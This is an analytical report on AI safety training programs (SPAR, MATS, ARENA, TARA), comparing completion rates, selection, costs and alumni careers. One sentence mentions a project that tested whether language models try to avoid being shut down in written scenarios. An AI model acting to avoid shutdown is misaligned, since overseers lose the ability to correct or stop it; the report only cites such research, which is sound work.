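SPAR seems to have credited the wrong round in at least one of its claims. In its announcement of the May 11, 2025 Demo Day, SPAR (2025) wrote that NeurIPS and ICML had already accepted projects from that spring's round. Work on those projects had begun on February 10, after the ICML deadline, and NeurIPS announces its decisions in September, so the acceptances very likely belonged to earlier rounds. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025), the announcement for the following Demo Day, credited previous rounds instead.

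The 2023 round is easier to check because BASIS named the work. Its list, which it called incomplete, has three write-ups from about a dozen projects. One is a paper on using GPT-4 to detect misinformation, which a student workshop at a major language-technology conference accepted. Another tested whether language models try to avoid being shut down in written scenarios, and the third compared methods for checking explanations of what a neural network computes. So at least a quarter of the projects led to something public within a few months and with no budget. That is respectable for a first attempt, though the list doesn't show that most projects did so.

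Neither SPAR nor Kairos has published a completion rate or the number of dropouts. The closest substitute is the number of projects at Demo Day, but SPAR announced these figures before each event, so they show how many projects the organizers expected. For May 2025, it announced more than 40 projects out of the 46 on offer, or at least 87%. For December 2025, it announced more than 90, although Kairos had given the size of that round as 80. The smaller number may be an early count, because SPAR described 130 or more projects as a 50% increase, which implies about 90 in the fall.

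Even an exact count of projects would miss people who left while their teammates carried on. SPAR requires written reports during the round, so its staff probably know roughly who dropped out. Publishing the number of dropouts would take little extra work and would be the most useful addition to the public information about the program.

### Around 80 people in full-time roles

Kairos traced roughly 80 people from across its programs to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations, but it has not published how many of them had been in SPAR. Pathfinder probably accounts for a good part of the total, because its participants already run AI safety groups and are likely more committed than the average SPAR applicant.

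Kairos's own view of its participants supports this. When it discusses its most promising people, it means roughly the top 10% at SPAR and the top 30% at Pathfinder. In fall 2025 that would have been about 31 people from SPAR and 20 of the 65 in Pathfinder. If the jobs were divided in the same proportion, about 50 of the 80 would have gone to SPAR participants. This is a rough guess, and it ignores Kairos's other programs, such as its workshops and its residency for people who do organizational rather than research work.

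Kairos calls the count conservative, which is plausible because it excludes people doing safety work at employers that Kairos doesn't regard as aligned with its mission. It may also exclude doctoral students, if Kairos doesn't treat a PhD as a full-time role.

Kairos's job advertisements give an approximate total to compare with the 80. In September 2026, Kairos (2026) wrote that it had trained more than 1,200 people in just over two years, and 80 is about 7% of that. But more than 400 of the 1,200 were in the SPAR round that ended in mid-May, so many had had little time to find a job. About a year earlier, Kairos had put the total at over 600 and claimed to have helped "dozens" into AI safety roles. If all 80 came from those 600, the share would be 13%.

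Both percentages could be too high. Kairos searched all its historical data, which may include people from SPAR's rounds before 2024, who are not among the 1,200. The percentages also don't account for participants who were already working on AI safety when they applied. SPAR admits doctoral students and mid-career professionals, so there may be some, but Kairos has not published how many. Releasing the results of its participant surveys would help to show this.

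One SPAR participant, Greta, wrote in a testimonial that Google offered her an AI safety role during the program and that she started just as it ended. She credited SPAR with giving her valuable experience and strengthening her interest. But the offer came within three months of her joining, so she was probably already a strong candidate and may well have got a similar job without SPAR, perhaps somewhat later.

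Kairos also estimates that the most promising people in its programs now take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If so, more of them would probably have moved into AI safety without any program, and Kairos can claim credit for a smaller share of the 80 than it could have a few years ago.

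Kairos now also thinks that short in-person workshops are the best way it knows to move people who have already heard about AI safety into full-time work. In 2026 it took over one such series, the Global Challenges Project, and expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. Kairos has published no figures comparing the workshops with SPAR. Its opinion is still some evidence, because it runs the largest part-time program and might be expected to favor that format.

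## MATS: a full-time residential fellowship

MATS spends a lot on each participant, whereas SPAR keeps the cost of each extra participant low. MATS pays participants, houses them near one another and employs staff to follow every project. According to MATS, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, about half as many as Kairos trained in just over two years. The cohorts are growing, with 63 people in winter 2023–24 and 126 offers made for summer 2026. MATS also added its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three rounds a year.

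### What participants get

MATS groups its participants into streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. Applicants and streams rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. In summer 2025, MATS had 98 participants and 57 mentors (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025, *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*). Its mentors have fewer participants each than mentors at SPAR, where projects averaged about four participants in fall 2025.

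MATS promises only an hour a week with a mentor, but most participants seem to get more. In winter 2023–24 the median participant reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three. For MATS's retrospective on that winter, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked mentors what they would have to give up to take on one more participant, and 95% said it would take time from their own projects.

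Research managers take some of that work off the mentors. The median participant that winter thought a research manager had helped them get 10% more done, but put the gain at only 10 productive hours. The two answers don't fit together well, since 10% of a 400-hour program is 40 hours. The median participant valued the meetings as much as a $1,000 grant, and the median mentor as much as a $3,000 grant. For most participants, then, the benefit was modest. It could be larger at SPAR, which plans to hire research managers for its less experienced mentors.

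Living and working together seems to matter at least as much as the mentoring. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says his organization almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could get to know people and watch their research progress without committing to anything.

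The MATS stipend was $40 an hour in summer 2023. Alumni surveyed afterward said they would have come for an average of $2,160 a month, about a third of that rate, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. For the next cohort, MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, cut the rate to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people. The winter 2027 stipend is $1,600 a week, which is again $40 an hour. Rocket and colleagues pointed out that the survey left out people who didn't attend because the stipend was too low. The answers still show that many participants arrived more committed than typical job seekers, since they would have worked full-time for two months without pay.

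For winter 2027, MATS also offers participants money for computing, up to $16,000 a month (two and a half times the stipend) on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others.

### Keeping a job or a degree

MATS gives little encouragement to applicants who hope to keep a job or stay enrolled full-time. It allows some strong candidates to work 20 hours a week, but they must still join its core activities and most organized events. MATS says that applicants who need a J1 visa to enter the United States can take part part-time only remotely or from the UK, and it does not support visas for its London office. About half of all participants come from outside the United States, so this rules out a part-time place in Berkeley for many of them.

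MATS is more flexible about dates and location. It may let people with earlier commitments arrive late or leave early. It also considers remote participation, especially for people with family obligations, though the decision depends mainly on the mentor. Five of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24 participated remotely throughout.

Many students still take part. In winter 2023–24, 48% of participants were pursuing a degree. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported 30% for the summer before, even though most students are free in summer. Some evidently paused their studies or persuaded a supervisor to let them go. One alumnus wrote that leaving temporarily to do unrelated work had slightly affected his relationship with his PhD supervisor. Another returned to his PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Taking this time off is harder for people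 with ordinary jobs. In the winter cohort, 21% said that without MATS they would probably have been working at a technology company outside AI safety, and few such companies would give a new employee three months off.

### Who gets in

The most detailed figures on applicants come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses generated on May 10, 2026, to help plan selection for the autumn cohort. The data include applications, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, so the tables are more reliable.

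The numbers for summer 2026 come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

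Early in the selection process, one language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and others scored the rest against written criteria. For empirical research, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Scoring removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. Mentors therefore saw about a third of the applicants, whereas at SPAR each mentor judges everyone who applies to their project.

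In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied to MATS and 15% got in. Acceptance rates vary by mentor, and that winter they ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Since then, the number of places has doubled and applications have grown fivefold. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors' time was scarce and they expected most of the program's impact to come from a few exceptional people.

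MATS applicants are well educated, and they became more so between the sixth cohort, in summer 2024, and the ninth. The share with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, according to the table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The summary under the table gives the opposite trend for both shares. For summer 2026 the table lists a doctoral share of only 8%, but that column adds up to 75%, so the education level of about a quarter of the pool is probably missing.

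Of the people MATS admitted in winter 2023–24, 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, 30% had or were pursuing a master's degree, 38% had a bachelor's or were in college, and 3% had no college education. A newcomer without a graduate degree can get in, but will usually need strong technical skills. That winter, 40% of accepted participants had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants.

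### Who leaves early

MATS does not regularly publish a completion rate for its main program. Mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24, which suggests at least 89% stayed long enough for an evaluation. Some of the other seven may have finished too, since mentors can forget to fill in the form.

The extension that followed, from April to July 2024, has a clearer record. MATS wrote in its retrospective that all 36 participants worked full-time on their projects and that nobody left early. This is the best result any program has reported, but the participants were heavily selected. Anyone who had lost interest during the winter had little reason to apply, and MATS accepted 72% of the 50 applicants based on a mentor's endorsement, a research plan and outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

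About 45% of the 36 worked remotely, so distance alone did not make people quit. Unlike most remote volunteers, they had a grant to live on, a project already under way and a mentor who had vouched for them. Some felt isolated, and a few struggled with motivation. Of those who signed up for a desk at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, 17% rarely or never used it.

Payment may also have kept people in the main program that winter. AI Safety Support offered its grants to people who completed it, so anyone who quit risked losing money. AI Safety Camp's organizers had a similar incentive in mind, but their payment would have been $1,000 in total, while the MATS stipend was $4,800 a month.

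Mentors sometimes withdraw as well. The 2026 analysis lists three streams that dropped out before or during the summer round.

### Ten weeks are short for a paper

The extension participants had already done 10 weeks of full-time research. Most said that by the end of those weeks they had only begun to gain momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish. Many said that the extension is often the only place where people produce work that outsiders can judge.

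The schedule of the main program helps explain this. Participants spend the early weeks choosing a project and learning a new subfield, and they hand in a research plan about halfway through. One alumnus complained that the plan and a practice talk took quite a bit of time away from research. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of participants still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in the field. Their mentors judged 77% of them capable of writing a first-author paper for a top conference, but most such papers had not yet been written.

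The 2024 extension lasted almost 17 weeks, or about 660 hours at 40 hours a week. With the main program, a participant would have worked more than 1,000 hours. The NeurIPS deadline fell about seven weeks into the extension, and many people planned their work around it. Roughly 75% eventually published something, counting blog posts and code. MATS reports in one place that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of everyone, and in another that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Only 16 people answered one survey and 18 the other, so both figures come from small samples.

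MATS has since lengthened the extension to 6 or 12 months and now funds it itself. To continue, participants need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers judge their work from the main program without knowing whose it is. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply. Since about 75% of all participants continue, nearly everyone must be applying, which suggests that most people finish the 12 weeks with unfinished work. In spring 2024, only 57% of the cohort continued.

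However, the extension may do less for publication than participants believe. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its analysis groups the 106 replies from the fourth cohort onward by the last phase each person took part in. Combining the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts gives a rough comparison of people who stopped after the main program with people who stayed for the extension.

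| Last phase, cohorts 5–7 | Respondents | Published since | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | 27 | 74% | 41% |
| Extension | 36 | 81% | 42% |

The difference is small. The extension may still help, because those who left after the main program may have gone on to a PhD or a research job where they kept publishing, and they had more time to do so before the survey. Respondents also volunteered for the survey. But the table suggests that many participants need more time to do research after 10 or 12 weeks, which they can get elsewhere. The eighth cohort had barely finished its main program when the survey went out, and only 36% of its respondents had published anything.

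### Where alumni go

The 2024 alumni survey had 72 respondents, or 46% of the alumni from the winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 cohorts. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning methods for making AI systems follow human intentions or for limiting the harm from systems that don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these make 78%, close to MATS's latest figure of 75%, but MATS does not say whether the newer figure includes independent researchers. This matters because an independent researcher on a short grant may be looking for a job. One respondent found living on such grants too stressful and, after years of applications, had started to doubt whether he would add much to the field.

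The survey's categories were also broad. The descriptions that MATS chose as representative included those of a first-year graduate student continuing research from the program and a co-founder of an AI safety company. One alumnus was working on an AI Safety Camp project, having moved from a full-time program to a part-time one, the reverse of the usual route.

Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Alumni most often said the program had helped by improving their skills and giving them something to show employers, while 8% of those who had got past the first interview thought it had not helped at all. Very few respondents reported working on making AI more capable. MATS first counted five, then corrected this to three, two of whom had replied too late for the published statistics.

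The program harmed a few people's plans. One alumnus thought he would have improved more as an engineer if he had stayed in his job. Another left feeling he had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved, though he wondered whether that was for the better.

Outcomes were weaker after the spring 2024 extension. About five months later, 18 of the 36 participants answered a follow-up survey. Eleven were working on AI safety full-time, four were doing some related work and three had no paid position. Six of the 18 were independent researchers. Most had hoped to join an established safety team, many of them at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who aimed for such a company and got a safety job there. One person joined a leading AI company in a technical role outside safety. Five months is a short time for a job search, and these people had chosen a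 long period of independent work instead of applying earlier. Even so, a full-time program with a 15% acceptance rate and months of extra funding did not lead smoothly to employment. MATS attributed this to the shortage of positions and its own lack of career coaching.

The 2025 survey is more recent, but its job figures are not credible. Summed across cohorts, the table shows about 95% of respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. It also lists all 18 respondents from the latest extension at leading AI companies, although that extension had just begun. The accompanying summary instead gives 50–80% or more at safety organizations. Whoever made the table probably misread the answers, perhaps by counting employers that alumni were interested in. The publication columns look plausible, but they come from the same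 table and deserve some caution.

### Criticism of its direction and selection

In 2024, critics of MATS mostly objected to the research it supported. Interpretability made up 52% of the presentations at the end of the winter 2023–24 program. When MATS asked participants which organizations they wanted to meet at a career fair, the 23 who replied put Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the top. A commenter who worked on AI policy argued that MATS chooses both the mentors and the participants, so it can't treat their interests as a given. He would have added many more governance mentors, because large AI companies can already hire excellent technical people and governments struggle to.

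One MATS mentor, a Google DeepMind employee, replied that safety teams at the companies do useful work and are a good place for inexperienced researchers to learn. MATS's leaders said they had been looking for governance mentors with little success. They had approached seven for summer 2023, and only one was interested. MATS already planned to reduce the share of interpretability, and for winter 2027 it has separate tracks for policy and governance, forecasting, biosecurity and founding organizations. Technical experiments still dominate. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people with offers had selected the empirical track, although applicants could select several.

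An alumnus who took part in summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought that the average quality of participants had slipped slightly, but that the 2023 cohort had more very weak ones. He partly agreed with a critic's claim that half of all participants could not explain, at the end of the program, why AI might threaten human existence. He blamed a selection process that rewards coding and machine learning experience, and proposed a closed-book test of basic arguments about AI risk.

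Others disagreed with the alumnus. One commenter argued that senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mainly needs people who can run experiments, and that someone can build useful research tools without worrying about extinction. The commenter's critics answered that nobody controls what participants do after the program, and that people who understand the danger are less likely to take jobs making AI more powerful. The commenter then partly changed his mind, accepting that mentors may choose whoever will finish the current project and neglect how candidates will use their skills later. MATS could correct for this, since it has far more capable applicants than places. But nobody in the discussion had measured participants' understanding of AI risk, and the alumnus said that most people he met were very concerned about it.

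In a reply to Arb Research, the firm that assessed AI Safety Camp, MATS chief executive Ryan Kidd addressed whether participants needed the program. He wrote that MATS aims more to speed up people already heading for AI safety than to convert newcomers. He thought their alternatives were worse, because without such a program a junior researcher would have to find a grant, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered emails. He added that many rejected applicants are already proficient researchers or engineers who cannot find anything better.

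Participants' answers partly support Kidd. In winter 2023–24, 24% said that without MATS they would have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. For most people in these two groups, the program supplied guidance they would have lacked. But they would have done alignment research anyway, so they belong to the baseline. His argument also doesn't show whether MATS picks the right people, since a program can help all its participants and still pass over others who would have accomplished more with the place.

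In a separate comment, Kidd asked what the benefits of a randomized trial would be and set out the case for one himself. MATS would choose among its applicants by lot and learn after 6 to 18 months how much difference the program had made. Writing about independent evaluations of AI safety work more generally, he warned that early results could mislead, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Even without a lottery, MATS could compare participants with people on its waitlist. In summer 2026 it waitlisted 63 people whom at least one stream had ranked. In a year or two, it could ask those who never got a place what they were doing and compare their answers with those of participants. Some selection effect would remain, but the comparison would overstate the program's effect far less than a survey of alumni alone.

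## ARENA and TARA: one curriculum taught full-time and on Saturdays

TARA (the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator) teaches part of ARENA's machine-learning course on Saturdays, with ARENA's permission, to people in the Asia-Pacific region who can't leave a job or a degree for five weeks. Neither program has research mentors. In both, participants work through the same kind of exercises in pairs, then finish with a short project.

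Comparing ARENA and TARA helps show whether people can learn the technical skills for AI safety research in their spare time. It provides very little evidence about whether they can do the research in their spare time, because a project of a week or three Saturdays is too short to test that. The two programs also admit different people and ask them different survey questions, so the comparison is rough even for teaching.

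### Five weeks in London

ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the shared office that some MATS participants used during their extension. The first week, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, a programming library for building them. The second covers interpretability and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In the last week, participants do their own project and hear talks about careers.

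Teaching days start with a lecture. Participants then program in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over through Slack. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair people who work well together.

The most recent round, ARENA 8.0, ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026. It drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the round before, and ARENA selected participants with a coding test and interviews. ARENA gives the number selected as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Eight of the 35 could not come, and 26 of the 27 who started finished (96%). Everyone seems to have finished the previous round, ARENA 7.0. *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* (Scriven, 2026) reports that ARENA surveyed all 29 participants at the start and again on the last day.

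ARENA says it is not an entry-level program. Of the 26 participants in its latest round, 12 had a PhD or were working toward one, and eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship. Only one was working as a software engineer, compared with seven in the previous round.

About a quarter of the people ARENA selected for its two 2026 rounds were unable to attend, nine of 34 in the first round and eight of 35 in the second. ARENA attributes this to a mixture of personal circumstances. It gives about six weeks' notice, but participants get no salary during the five-week program.

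### What ARENA's participants say they learned

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 at the start and on the last day. The table gives the averages for the three most recent rounds, along with participants' estimates of how long the same material would have taken them to learn alone.

| Round | Participants | Enjoyment | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Estimated time alone |
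|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 8.9 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 weeks |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 9.7 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 weeks |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 8.8 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 weeks |

The gains are between 2.4 and 3.6 points in every subject and round. They are larger on ARENA's questions about particular tasks. In the latest round, participants' confidence that they could build a deep Q-network agent, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, rose from 3.3 to 7.9. These answers are probably more reliable than the general ratings, since people can more easily judge whether they could write a certain program than how much they know about a subject. They are still self-assessments, though, and ARENA has published no test scores from before and after the program.

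Some participants in the September 2025 round thought their starting scores had been too high, because they hadn't yet known how much there was to learn. If so, the figures understate their progress. ARENA then began asking participants how accurate their starting scores had been. In January 2026, roughly equal numbers thought they had overrated themselves, underrated themselves or been about right. In the latest round, most thought they had been about right.

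The scores also vary from round to round for reasons unrelated to format. ARENA 7.0 had essentially the same structure as 6.0, yet average enjoyment rose by 0.8 points and the final score for interpretability by 0.9. A one-point gap between ARENA and a Saturday course would therefore mean little.

Participants in the latest round estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material from the four taught weeks alone. One of them said that the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation, without which the learning might never have happened. Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. ARENA publishes its exercises online, so for most people the alternative to a course is to work through them alone and perhaps give up.

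The most common complaint about the teaching was its pace. Around ten of the 26 had some criticism of the morning lectures, usually that they were rushed, and some people got through only about half of the interpretability material. Six wanted a longer program, mainly to review what they had learned. A weekly course gives people time to do that, though they may also forget material between sessions.

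### Fourteen Saturdays

TARA's first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March 1 to May 31, 2025. Its organizers, Gardner-Challis and Castaing (2025), describe it in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*. Participants met in their own city from 9:30 to 5:00 every Saturday. Each day began with an hour-long lecture, after which they programmed in pairs, changing partners weekly. One teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, supported participants in both cities remotely.

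Each Saturday covered about one day of ARENA. At that speed ARENA's 25 days would have taken 25 weeks, so the organizers left out reinforcement learning and shortened most of the rest.

| Subject | ARENA, days | TARA, Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 | 3 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 3 |
| Project | 5 | 3 |
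| Total | 25 | 14 |

TARA offered 56% of the ARENA course when measured in days, but the gap in hours was smaller. Fourteen Saturdays of 7.5 hours come to 105 hours. In the 11 weeks before the project phase, participants also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes during the week, which adds about 38 hours. The total is about 143 hours, or 71% of ARENA's 200, not counting any weekday work on the projects. A TARA participant therefore spent almost 11 hours on material that ARENA covers in an eight-hour day. Some of the extra time probably went into remembering the previous week, and some into the consolidation that ARENA's participants wanted.

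TARA left out reinforcement learning, a subject in which teaching seems to help a great deal, and kept three Saturdays of evaluations, where it seems to help least. ARENA's latest participants thought that they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn reinforcement learning on their own, the longest estimate for any week of the course, and only 1.3 weeks to learn evaluations. They believed that ARENA had saved them 5.6 weeks in total, and reinforcement learning accounted for 2.3 of those, or about 40%. In the previous round, its share was 37%. Leaving out reinforcement learning makes more sense if TARA's participants wanted to work on evaluations or interpretability, but several asked for it in their feedback. TARA included it in the list of topics when advertising its first 2026 round, which was also 14 weeks long.

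### Nineteen of twenty-one

TARA admitted 21 of the 46 applicants to its first round (46%), based mainly on their written applications and without interviews. The latest ARENA admitted about 6%. TARA's organizers had announced the program only about seven weeks before it began, and they thought that more applicants, a coding assessment and interviews would improve later rounds. The first round's participants included software engineers, students up to master's level and academic researchers in machine learning, and 45% worked full-time.

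To complete TARA, participants had to attend at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and present a project. Nineteen did so, a completion rate of 90%. The groups were so small that one more finisher would have raised TARA's rate to 95%, close to ARENA's 96%.

The requirements also differ. A TARA participant could miss four Saturdays and still finish. Someone who attended only ten Saturdays and did the average amount of weekday study would have worked about 113 hours, a little over half of ARENA's total.

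The organizers asked everyone for a deposit of 150 Australian dollars (about US$100) and gave back A$165 to those who finished. This cost almost nothing, unlike the stipends that AI Safety Camp proposed. If the two people who dropped out lost their deposits, the organizers kept A$300 and paid A$285 in bonuses.

Every participant paid the deposit, so it is unclear whether it kept anyone in the program. A$150 is a small sum to a software engineer, though perhaps enough to encourage attendance. The deposit may also have put off applicants who doubted that they would finish, which would raise the completion rate without changing anyone's behavior. Meeting the same ten or so people every week, with a partner expecting them, could easily have mattered more to participants. TARA advertised its first 2026 round as free and did not mention a deposit.

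Participants thought the structure mattered. On average they gave themselves a 41.8% chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. If those estimates were accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished without TARA, so the program added about 11. But the question was about the whole ARENA curriculum, and TARA had taught them little more than half of it. People also tend to overestimate how well they will keep to a plan, especially one with no deadline, so the true figure may well be below 41.8%. On the other hand, they were answering a survey from organizers they liked at the end of the course, and may have overstated how much they had needed it.

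### Does a Saturday course keep 70% of the quality?

Gardner-Challis and Castaing claim that TARA's format keeps "70%+ of the quality" of existing training programs, but they don't define quality or explain where the figure comes from. It is consistent with TARA's share of ARENA's hours (71%) but higher than its share of the curriculum (56%).

Learning would be the best measure, but TARA did not ask participants about their skills both before and after the program, so their gains can't be compared with those at ARENA. Each week, it asked them how confident they were that they could explain that week's main ideas to a newcomer. They were moderately to very confident, and least confident after week 8, which covered a small model trained on the board game Othello.

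Satisfaction was high in both programs. TARA's participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.43 out of 10 on average, and ARENA's rated their enjoyment between 8.8 and 9.7 in the last three rounds. The scores can't be compared directly because the questions were different, and people who have spent 14 Saturdays or five weeks on a program are likely to rate it highly.

TARA has since described some of these results loosely. In an advertisement for the 2026 round, it wrote that 94% of participants would recommend the program. Eighteen out of 19 would be 95%, so the figure is probably the average score of 9.43 misreported as a share of people. In the same advertisement, TARA wrote that 89% were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, but the organizers originally reported 15 of 19, or 79%.

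Both programs asked participants whether the course was the right length. At TARA, seven of the 19 respondents thought it was about right, seven a little too long and five a little too short. The organizers concluded that 14 weeks was a good length. At the latest ARENA, 20 of 26 found the length just right, and over the last three rounds only two of 82 found the program too long. TARA's participants were more likely to find the course too long even though they had covered less material. The survey left out people who had dropped out, so the true share who found TARA too long is probably a little higher. Giving up Saturdays for 14 weeks seems to wear on people more than five intense weeks, so lengthening TARA to restore the missing 11 days could add to the strain.

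Pair programming also worked less well at TARA. Participants were sometimes not fully engaged in their pairs, and some felt slowed down by differences in skill. Pairing caused disagreement at ARENA too, but its 26 participants work together every day, which gives each person many more possible partners than half of TARA's 21 would, and ARENA can use its daily forms to help choose pairs.

The largest difference between the two programs may be how much contact participants have with the field outside class. When ARENA asked its latest participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 39 things they named were skills and 12 were personal connections. They rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and many said they had learned most about the field over lunch with people from other programs. One participant in the January round doubted that they would have succeeded remotely. TARA's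 classes also met in person, but in cities with few AI safety researchers, and its organizers wanted to add guest talks and introductions to researchers.

So 70% is a fair guess for the exercises but probably too high for the experience as a whole. For someone who can't spend five weeks in London, though, the alternative to TARA is studying alone, and the evidence that TARA is better than that is stronger than the evidence for the 70% figure.

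### What a place costs

TARA's first round cost A$18,880, against a budget of A$22,856. This was A$899 for each of the 21 participants, or A$994 for each of the 19 who finished. If 11 of those 19 would not have finished the curriculum without TARA, as their own estimates suggest, it spent about A$1,700 on each additional finisher. Most of the cost was fixed, so each extra participant would have added only A$382 until the organizers needed a second teaching assistant. Ryan Kidd of MATS funded the round.

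The figure leaves out much of the work. One organizer noted that the organizers had volunteered or been paid from other grants. The venues were also free. The organizer thought the format would still cost between a fifteenth and a fifth as much as in-person fellowships, while the first round might have cost less than a twentieth as much.

ARENA has published no cost per participant, but its grants allow a rough estimate. According to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), ARENA received £845,790 (about US$1.04 million) in January 2025. Scriven counts the January 2026 round as part of the "2025 grant period". If the grant paid for the three rounds from ARENA 5.0 to 7.0, at about 28 people each, it covered about £10,000 (US$12,300) per person. An earlier grant of £245,895, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), would come to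 about £8,800 per person if it paid for a single round of the same size. Either grant may also have paid for other work, such as writing the exercises that TARA and many people studying alone now use.

At about 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, TARA's A$899 is about US$580, so ARENA costs roughly 21 times as much. That fits the organizer's figure for the first round. A fifth to a fifteenth of ARENA's cost would be US$800 to US$2,500 per person, which seems reasonable once TARA pays its staff. *One week left* (2026), an advertisement for teachers for TARA's second 2026 round, offers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or A$14,560 per teacher over 14 weeks. TARA planned for about 26 participants per teaching assistant in the first 2026 round. At that ratio, teaching would cost about A$560 (US$360) per participant, not counting pay for organizers.

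Participants' own costs favor TARA even more. A software engineer who takes five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA can lose more in salary than ARENA spends on their place, while a TARA participant keeps their full salary.

TARA has grown quickly since that first round. Its founder, Kyriacos, wrote in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* that it had accepted about 75 people across six cities, from Melbourne to Tokyo, for the round that began in March 2026, and had nine places left. It considered twelve cities for the second 2026 round, including Delhi, Hong Kong and Auckland. The results TARA advertised in July 2026 do not include a completion rate for the March round, which would help to show whether the earlier 90% was due to luck, the deposit or the format.

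Gardner-Challis and Castaing believe the model could train more than 1,000 people a year. With 26 participants per assistant, that would take about 38 teaching posts a year. TARA wants its teachers to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, but its first-round graduates have completed little more than half of it, so for now TARA has to find most of its teachers elsewhere.

### Jobs and fellowships

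ARENA's reports count jobs on the last day of the program, which is too early to measure its effect. Six of the 26 participants in the latest round had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before ARENA began, so those jobs aren't evidence that the program worked. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA. Eight more were applying for jobs in the field, five planned to, and one was going into related work on biosecurity. In the January round, four participants were in hiring processes, one of which came about directly through ARENA.

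The earlier rounds raise the same difficulty. In September 2025, four participants held offers to start or continue full-time safety work. For the ARENA 5.0 round, *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report* lists eight. Some of these people were continuing in jobs they already had, so ARENA did not move them into the field, though it may have made them better at the work.

TARA followed its participants for longer. At the end of the course, one had accepted a place in a research program and three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects. Six months later, TARA reported that 29% had won places in competitive fellowships such as SPAR and LASR, 29% had moved into AI safety roles, and two projects had led to published research. TARA did not say how many people these percentages were based on. It can't be the 19 who finished, since five would be 26% and six would be 32%. The 29% could be six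 of the 21 who started or, if only some participants replied, five of 17 or four of 14.

TARA's one-year figure covers 15 graduates, of whom nine (60%) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role. Among all 19 graduates, the share would be between 47% and 68%, depending on how many of the other four had done so. Including the two people who dropped out lowers the bottom of the range to 43%.

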